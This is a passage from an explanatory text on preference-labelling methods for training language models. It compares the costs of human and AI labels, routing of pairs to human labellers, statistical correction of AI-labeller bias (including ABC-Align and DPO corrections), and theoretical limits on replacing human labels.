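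An expert's time may be better spent correcting rubrics than choosing between answers, because a criterion affects every answer the policy writes to its prompt, while a label affects only one pair. A mistake in a criterion also affects all of those answers, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed with rubrics that led to sycophancy.

### What a label costs

Published prices for AI labels vary a good deal, even within one year. *JudgeLM* (2023), which trained small models to act as judges, reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4. The table compares this with prices from studies discussed earlier.

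| Source | Labeller | Price per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | Crowdworkers | $300 |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated crowd of AI annotators | $12 |
| *JudgeLM*, 2023 | GPT-4 | about $40 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 2025 | Language model | $1.10 |

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Labels from the simulated crowd cost less than *JudgeLM*'s, partly because most of the crowd's annotators used models cheaper than GPT-4.

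The price of an AI label depends on how much text the model reads and writes. If the labeller judges each pair in both orders, the cost per pair is

$$2\,(T_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens read or written and $P$ the price per token. Suppose the instructions take 400 tokens, the prompt 300 and the two answers 400 each, and the labeller writes 300 tokens of reasoning. With assumed prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, 1,000 labels cost $6. A model five times as expensive would bring that to $30.

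Long reasoning raises the price much more. If the labeller writes 3,000 tokens before each verdict, the same 1,000 labels cost $33 with the cheaper model and $165 with the more expensive one. The $165 is over half of what Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers in 2023, so the strongest AI labeller isn't always a small fraction of the human price.

Expert labels cost much more. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check two long answers, each pair costs $25, or $25,000 per 1,000 pairs (these figures are also invented). At that rate, even the expensive reasoning model is about 150 times cheaper.

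Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with the data typically delivered over six weeks. That sum would buy 1.7 million labels at the crowdworkers' price, but only 20,000 at the specialist's. Teams spend the first weeks calibrating the instructions, and they tend to throw out a larger share of those early batches than of later ones. They hope to see the data improve the model by week four or five, but a team without a working training process may have to keep collecting labels on answers from a model it doesn't trust.

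Human preference data has drawbacks beyond the price per label. According to Lambert, vendors favour large customers, and their default contracts often forbid buyers from openly releasing what they make with the data. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of these datasets probably never reach a final model. For these reasons, many new teams don't use human preference data.

### Which pairs should people label?

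A developer who can afford some human labels can use routing, which is meant to send people the pairs on which their judgement will make the most difference. The alternative is to spread the human labels at random over the dataset. Lee and colleagues gained nothing from adding AI labels to human ones, and Xia and colleagues give a reason to expect little from simply mixing the two.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed one way to divide the labelling between people and AI in *Hybrid Preferences*. They collected both human and AI labels for the same pairs and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They then trained another model to predict a reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs people had labelled. For a new dataset, they use these predictions to search for the division with the highest predicted score. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did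 better than those trained on only human or only AI labels.

Xu and colleagues need no such collection of past results. They train a reward model on AI labels and then use it to look for mistakes in those same labels. For each pair, they compute the margin

$$\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where the AI labeller chose $y_w$. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern in the dataset. A margin near zero means that the reward model found little to separate the answers, and a strongly negative one means that the label conflicts with most of the others.

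Suppose the developers trust AI labels with margins above +2. They reverse those below −2 without human review, assuming they are probably mistakes, and have people label pairs from −2 upwards until that round's budget runs out. They then train a new reward model on the trusted AI labels and the human labels, repeating each human label several times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

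People labelled about 6 percent of the dialogue pairs and 7 percent of the summary pairs. The final reward model's labels matched held-out human choices 89.6 percent of the time on dialogue and 88.0 percent on summaries, up from 74.7 and 78.8 percent for GPT-4o. The next table shows win rates against the SFT model after DPO, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
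| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Routing | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini made no difference on summaries, where routing reached 62.4 percent. Routing even beat using human labels throughout, which Xu and colleagues attribute to cleaner data. In routing, the final reward model relabelled every pair, which would reduce the effect of individual annotators' mistakes, while the policy in the last row learned directly from the original human labels. Cleaning the human labels in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

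The experiments don't isolate the benefit of choosing the right pairs, either. After five rounds on dialogue, the full method reached 87.7 percent accuracy. With the same number of targeted human labels, but without repeating them or filtering out doubtful AI labels, accuracy was 75.8 percent, compared with 75.7 percent with no human labels. The gain therefore depended heavily on the repetition and filtering. Randomly chosen human labels might also have done well with both, but the paper reports no such test.

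This kind of routing is also poorly suited to finding systematic bias. If an AI labeller nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns that preference and gives the biased labels large positive margins. The few labels where the labeller chose the shorter answer then stand out, and the method might reverse them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the trusted region, amounting to under 0.1 percent of the data. That would reveal a labeller that has badly misunderstood the task, but probably not a moderate preference for length.

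Difficult pairs aren't always the best use of people's time. *REAL* (2024) collects labels only on pairs whose answers are dissimilar, because annotators make fewer mistakes on them, and reports saving up to 65 percent of the annotators' work. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result, since *REAL* chooses which pairs to label at all, while they choose which AI labels to replace. But people will also disagree on some of the pairs that confuse an AI labeller, and a single person's choice on those pairs is mostly noise.

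Human labels can also guide the AI labeller on other pairs. For each new pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* showed several strong language models similar pairs that people had labelled, had them judge the new pair repeatedly, and combined the judgments. One human label can therefore influence many pairs that no person has seen.

### Whose preferences should people supply?

An AI labeller may predict some people's preferences well and others' badly. Having humans label the pairs with the largest expected errors improves results on average, but it can leave a minority badly represented. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget of human labels among people as well as pairs.

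They can't know in advance where the labeller is wrong, so they compare its prediction with those of three other models. If the labeller gives an answer a probability of $\hat p$ and the other models' average is $\hat\mu$, the expected error is

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^2$$

When the labeller and the other models all give 0.9, this comes to 0.09. If the others average only 0.6, it rises to 0.33, and the pair becomes a better candidate for a human label. The calculation doesn't detect a mistake that all four models share.

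The method then gives extra weight to people whose labels are currently least accurate, and to any group that is especially important for the application. In one of the paper's settings, the same expected improvement counts 2.5 times as much for a person whose labels score 0.7 for accuracy as for one whose labels score 0.9.

With that setting, using true labels for 20 percent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the performance gap between policies trained entirely on AI labels and those trained entirely on true labels. Performance here means how well the policies predicted preferences. But the "people" were profiles with synthetic preferences, and real people are less consistent and harder to describe in a profile.

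### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Manning's chapter summary gives a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is heavily biased but has little noise. Human labels have biases too, such as the crowdworkers' trust in an assertive tone. But if the rule is roughly right, developers can use a small sample of human labels to measure the AI labeller's bias and get most of their labels from the AI.

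Suppose people and an AI labeller both label the same 400 randomly chosen pairs. People choose the longer answer 40 percent of the time and the AI labeller chooses it 65 percent of the time, so the AI labeller's estimated bias is 25 points. If it chooses the longer answer in 64 percent of another 50,000 pairs, subtracting that bias gives an estimate that people would choose the longer answer in 39 percent of them.

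Whether this is better than ignoring the AI labels depends on how often people and the AI labeller disagree. The 400 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.4 points. If the two disagree on 35 percent of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so adding the 50,000 AI labels makes it slightly less precise. If they disagree on only 5 percent, with no overall bias, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Matching that without AI labels would take nearly five times as many human labels.

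The corrected DPO loss of Xia and colleagues applies the same subtraction to training. It works only if the human-labelled pairs resemble the large AI-labelled set. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the loss weights each human-labelled pair by the ratio of its probabilities under those models. These weights can become extreme, and a few pairs could then dominate the correction. For example, if one model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability 5 percent higher than the other does, the ratio for the whole answer is 131.

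The same condition makes routing and bias correction hard to combine. If a router picks pairs because the AI labeller seems unreliable on them, those pairs will exaggerate the labeller's average bias. To do both, a developer must either draw a separate random sample or adjust for how the router chose the pairs.

Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's loss of reward, compared with the best possible policy, grows no faster than

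$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of AI labels, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $\nu$ is the rate at which the two kinds disagree. $v$ is the complexity of the policies considered, and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the probabilities and weights. The last factor is the error in the estimated weights, which is zero if the same known model generated all the answers. The proof also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the middle term, cutting the disagreement rate from 40 to 10 percent has the same effect as quadrupling the number of human labels.

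The table below gives win rates for responses generated with little randomness. Plain DPO and corrected DPO both had trusted labels for a fifth of the pairs. The last column shows the share of the gap between plain DPO and DPO on fully trusted labels that the correction closed.

| Task | Plain DPO | Corrected DPO | DPO, all labels trusted | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
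| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak AI labeller | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

In the first three rows, the researchers made the "AI labels" by randomly reversing 40 percent of the trusted labels, which adds noise rather than the systematic bias that the method is meant to remove. Only the last row uses a real AI labeller, the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with a larger Qwen model standing in for people. The correction closed less of the gap in that row.

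The table shows that the correction is better than plain mixing. It doesn't show that the other labels helped, because the tests also didn't include a policy trained only on the trusted fifth of the labels.

Xia and colleagues also propose a second method, based on IPO. The AI labeller estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's, and the method then subtracts the labeller's average error on human-labelled pairs. In theory, errors in the labeller and in the weights multiply each other, so the result stays accurate if either is small.

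In practice the gain was modest. On summaries, again with an AI model standing in for people, the method raised the win rate from 66.2 to 71.7 percent. Fully trusted labels gave 85.3 percent, and an uncorrected offline version of IPO reached 73.1 percent.

Without human judgements, a developer can't tell how much of a judge's apparent bias, such as a preference for length, is a mistake, so correcting for it can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example from a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. People rated the longer summaries higher (correlation 0.79), and correcting the judge for length reduced the share of the best summaries it identified from 52 to 43 percent. The test covered only 20 articles.

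### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

An estimate of bias from a few dozen human labels is itself very noisy, and subtracting all of it can do more harm than good. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore let training apply only part of the correction. At each step they compute three gradients, which are the directions in which different labels would move the model:

$$\hat g = g_S + a\,(g_H - g_S) + b\,(g_L - g_S)$$

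The gradient $g_H$ comes from human labels on a small set of examples, $g_S$ from AI labels on the same set, and $g_L$ from AI labels on a large set. Setting $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1 gives ordinary training on AI labels, and setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0 uses only human labels. Setting both to 1 subtracts the full estimated bias, as Xia and colleagues do.

Any value of $a$ below 1 leaves some bias in the result. If AI labels are unlimited, the value with the smallest expected squared error is

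$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the AI labeller's bias and $S$ is the variation in the human gradient that the AI labels can't predict. Suppose $B^2$ is 0.01 and $S$ is 1 (invented values). With 50 human labels, the best choice is to apply a third of the correction. With 1,000, it is 91 percent. Nobody knows $B$ and $S$ beforehand, so the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training.

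Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models, using four AI labellers of different quality, including one with random weights. Trusted labels covered 5 percent of the training pairs. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs. The "unbiased correction" is an earlier method that keeps $a$ at 1.

| AI labeller | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Plain mixture | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
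|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random weights | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

With the two weakest labellers, plain mixing did worse than discarding the AI labels. ABC-Align did best in every row, but some of its advantage may come from steadier training or chance rather than from information in the AI labels. In the last row, the labeller agrees with the trusted labels only half the time, so its labels should add no information, yet accuracy rose by five points.

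The method also helped with DPO on UltraFeedback. With 5 percent trusted labels, the policy's implied scores ranked 72 percent of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 69 percent for the unbiased correction and 64 percent for trusted labels alone. However, the "human" labels came from GPT-4, the "AI" labels were the same labels with 10 percent reversed at random, and no one judged the policy's answers. Support for bias correction with real human and AI labels still comes more from mathematics than from experiments.

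### A limit of one half

Correcting AI labels so that no bias remains can save only a limited share of human labels, however many AI labels a developer buys. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and AI scores, the best such correction needs $1-\rho^2$ times as many human labels as using human labels alone. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25 percent of the human labels, and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81 percent.

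Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a model acting as judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones. Only half of its rejections are real errors, and $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so measuring the model's accuracy still takes 56 percent of the human labels needed without the judge. With errors of this kind, the share of labels still needed is $1/(2p)$ for a model and judge that are both right with probability $p$. This share falls towards one half as $p$ approaches 1, but never below it. In their tests, Dorner and colleagues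 found smaller savings than the theory allows.

The theorem is about evaluating models, not training them. It matters most to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to use as a judge. A smaller developer can often use a labeller that is much more accurate than its policy, and then the limit of one half doesn't apply. ABC-Align can use fewer human labels because it accepts some bias, but then the developer no longer knows that the result matches human preferences on average.

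### What developers still buy from people

Lambert, one of Tülu 3's developers, writes that professional workforces still produce preference data for the most popular models. He says that, beyond preference data, developers now pay people mainly to write prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Early on, they spent heavily on example answers, which other models can now often supply.

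People also check AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared the results of each round of AI labelling with a separate human-labelled set. This takes far fewer human labels than annotating the whole dataset. In the length example, 400 crowdworker labels would cost about $120 at the 2023 price and would easily reveal a 25-point bias, though not a 2-point one. At the hypothetical specialist's rate, the same check would cost $10,000.

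Xu and colleagues point out that when a developer fine-tunes a model on a customer's private documents, the customer's own specialists may be the only people allowed to read all the data.

Outsiders can learn little about how well this works in commercial models. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences are from Nvidia's HelpSteer series.
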